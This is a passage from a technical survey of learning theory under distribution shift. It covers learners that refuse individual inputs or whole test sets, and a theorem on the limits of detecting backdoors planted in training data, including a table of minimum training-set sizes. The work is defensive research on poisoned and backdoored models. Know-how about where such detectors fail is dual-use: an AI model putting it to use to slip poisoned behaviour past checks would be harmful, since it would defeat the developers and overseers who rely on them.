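The three points on the right side of the equation all lie in the support. If we draw $u$ and $v$ at random, each point is uniformly distributed over one of the three quarters that the training data cover. Squaring the equation and averaging shows that the mean squared error on the new inputs is at most nine times the mean squared error on $P$. This bound holds however steep the functions are.

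The guarantee fails if the two coordinates interact. The function $\max(0, x_1 - 0.5) \times \max(0, x_2 - 0.5)$ is zero on all the training inputs but reaches 0.25 at the far corner of the missing quarter.

### Refusing individual inputs

A learner that knows less about the true function can still avoid errors by refusing to answer. In the setting of Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, the learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. The true classifier belongs to a known class of VC dimension $V$ and applies to both distributions. The learner outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. For any $P$ and $Q$, with high probability,

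$$\Pr_P(\text{refuse}) + \Pr_Q(\text{answer wrongly}) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Their algorithm first trains a classifier $h$ in the usual way. It then searches the class for another that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which the two disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs. For example, suppose the classifiers are thresholds on a line, the training inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and all have label 0, and the new inputs are uniform on $[0, 2]$. A threshold just above 1 and a threshold at 2 fit the training data equally well, but they disagree on nearly half of the new inputs. The algorithm therefore refuses inputs above 1.

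When the search fails, $h$ is wrong on few of the accepted inputs. The true classifier is in the class and agrees with $h$ on the training data, so the search would have found it if $h$ were wrong on many of them. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, as *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains.

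The number of rounds also explains the error rate. Ignoring logarithms, a region defined by $1/\varepsilon$ classifiers that contains no training inputs has probability of about $V/(\varepsilon n)$ under $P$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{V/n}$. With $V = 10$ and 100,000 examples, the error rate is 1%, compared with 0.01% for learning without a shift. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the square root in general. If the best classifier in the class has an error of $\eta$ on both distributions, no guarantee can be better than about $\sqrt{\eta}$, so 1% label noise could mean 10% errors and refusals.

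The unlabelled inputs are essential, because an attacker who finds one error can repeat it many times. Another version of the theorem lets the attacker choose the new inputs after seeing $h$, as long as the learner then chooses which inputs to refuse. In the fifty-spike example, if outputs above one half count as "yes", the spiked model and the true function probably agree on all 10,000 training inputs, but they disagree on every input that the attacker has moved to a spike. If both functions are in the class, the algorithm refuses those inputs.

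However, the guarantee doesn't directly limit refusals under $Q$. The refusal rate under $Q$ is at most the rate under $P$ plus the total variation distance between the two. That distance is 1 when a perturbation moves every input off the support of $P$, so the learner may then refuse everything. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues also warn against using the method when it would mostly refuse one group of people, such as people with darker skin when a face classifier was trained mainly on lighter-skinned faces. They recommend collecting better data in that case.

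The search also takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the classifier in a class that best fits arbitrary labelled data. This problem is NP-hard even for some very simple classes.

### Refusing a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give up decisions about single inputs to get faster algorithms. Their learner either rejects the whole collection of new inputs or accepts it and outputs a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error on $Q$ must be at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. If $Q$ has the same input distribution as $P$, the learner must accept with high probability. These guarantees require no assumption about $Q$, but the efficient algorithms assume that the training inputs have a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

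One such algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as the average of $x_1$ or of $x_1^2x_2$. It rejects if any moment up to some degree differs noticeably between the new inputs and $P$. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. The proof requires every classifier in the class to lie between two polynomials that are close on average under $P$. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, polynomials that are close under $P$ are also close under $Q$, so the classifier between them stays close to both under $Q$.

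The run time depends heavily on the class and on label noise. For flat boundaries and Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, it is $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ if some boundary fits both distributions perfectly. Otherwise, it is about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, and the error bound includes a multiple of $\lambda$, the "joint accuracy" term from domain adaptation. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, these are roughly 40,000 and $10^{200}$ steps. For convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs time exponential in $d$, whereas ordinary learning needs time exponential only in about $\sqrt{d}$.

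*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the known lower bounds for learning with noisy labels do not directly apply here, because they concern learners whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. It therefore looks for a stricter definition of success to which those bounds would apply.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the method to richer models, namely neural networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, provided that large training inputs are rarer than under an exponential distribution. This result therefore requires the continuity condition again, but not the density condition.

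The original definition allows a learner to reject harmless shifts. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds a tolerance $\theta$ for small shifts. For decision trees that split the data with flat boundaries, its error bound is $\lambda$ plus the best possible training error plus $4\sqrt{\theta} + \varepsilon$. A tolerance of 1% therefore adds 40 percentage points to the bound, and a tolerance of 0.01% adds 4. The run time is also far too long to be practical. Even for a tree of depth 2 and size 4 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is a power of $(d+1)^\ell$ with $\ell$ around 25,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

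*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning with the option to reject a whole test set is as hard as learning with the option to reject individual inputs, up to polynomial factors, when $P$ can be any distribution. The proof uses a whole-set learner to build one that judges each input. When the whole-set learner rejects, it has told $m$ inputs from $Q$ apart from $m$ inputs from $P$. Replacing the inputs from $Q$ with inputs from $P$ one at a time must change its decision at some step, which yields a rule that distinguishes single inputs about $1/m$ better than chance. Combining many such rules divides the input space into regions where either the whole-set learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from one of the two distributions. The combined learner refuses inputs only in regions where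 nearly all of them come from $Q$.

Even flat boundaries are therefore hard to learn in this way without an assumption about $P$. A fast algorithm would solve a decades-old open problem in learning theory, which is how to learn rules of the form "these conditions, or those conditions, or ...". Klivans, Patel and colleagues also showed that a learner can learn flat boundaries efficiently for every $P$ and $Q$, refusing individual inputs where necessary, if it can obtain the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the new data. A developer with a reliable source of labels could use this method, but could not rely on a suspect model to provide them.

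### The limit on universal detection

These methods all restrict the true function, the class of models or the attacker. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether a detector could work against every possible alteration of the training data. In their setup, an attacker has, with probability one half, replaced a share of the training examples with draws from another distribution, and the detector must decide whether this happened. The theorem applies even to a detector that sees all $N$ training examples and has exact knowledge of the clean distribution.

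The altered and clean distributions must have a total variation distance of at least $1 - \beta$. If $\beta$ is positive and there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing against some attack. With a finite number $A$ of possible examples, a detector with a small error probability needs a training set on the order of $\sqrt{\beta A}$.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are uniform over all $A$ possibilities, and the attacker draws altered examples uniformly from a secret random subset containing a fraction $\beta$ of them. If $\beta$ is 0.1%, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999. But until some example occurs twice, a sample from the random subset cannot be distinguished from a sample from the whole. Repeats become likely only after about $\sqrt{\beta A}$ draws.

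For an error probability of 10% and $\beta = 0.1\%$, the theorem gives these minimum training sets:

| Dataset | Possible examples | Minimum training set |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | $10^{6}$ | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | $10^{13}$ | $10^{5}$ |
| Adult (census records) | $10^{22}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | $10^{1888}$ | $10^{942}$ |

Detection is possible when there are very few possible examples, but the guarantee still requires a lot of data. With only 100 possible examples and a tenth of the data altered, the sufficient condition that Pichler and colleagues prove requires about 3.8 million training examples.

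The theorem covers every alteration of the data, including many that would have no useful effect on a trained model. It therefore doesn't rule out detecting a particular kind of backdoor, and detectors for specific attacks do work. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attack or the data. They also observe that almost all published defences have been evaluated only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they raise false alarms on clean ones.

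Testable learning avoids the same obstacle by checking whether $P$ and $Q$ have similar low-degree moments, rather than whether they are close. Deciding whether they are close can take a number of samples exponential in the dimension, even in simple cases. Comparing low-degree moments takes far fewer, because it ignores any difference between $P$ and $Q$ that can't much affect a classifier in the chosen class.
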